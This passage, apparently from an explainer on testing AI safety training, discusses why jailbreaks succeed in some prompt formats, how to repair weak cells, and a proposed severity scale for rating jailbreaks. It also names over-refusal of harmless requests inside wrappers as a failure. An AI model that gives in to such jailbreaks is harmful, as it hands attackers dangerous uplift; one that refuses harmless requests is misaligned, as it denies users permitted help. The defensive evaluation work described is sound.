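The coverage explanation predicts the first two rows, and the robustness explanation predicts the third. A developer may well see both patterns at once, in different formats. More data is then the right remedy in some cells and a waste of effort in others, which is the main reason to run the search separately within the covered formats.

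Two other results need different fixes. If the model starts refusing harmless requests in the wrappers, it has learned to recognize the wrapper, and the training data needs more harmless examples like the sailor's knot. If a cell is strong with the default system prompt but weak with another, the safety examples should include a wider range of system prompts.

With hundreds of cells, some will always be weak, and the developer has to decide which to repair first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed rating jailbreaks by severity, much as security teams rate software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A $300 attack that gets reliable help with explosives would then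 rank well above a $3 attack that gets help only with something harmless, such as a paper boat.
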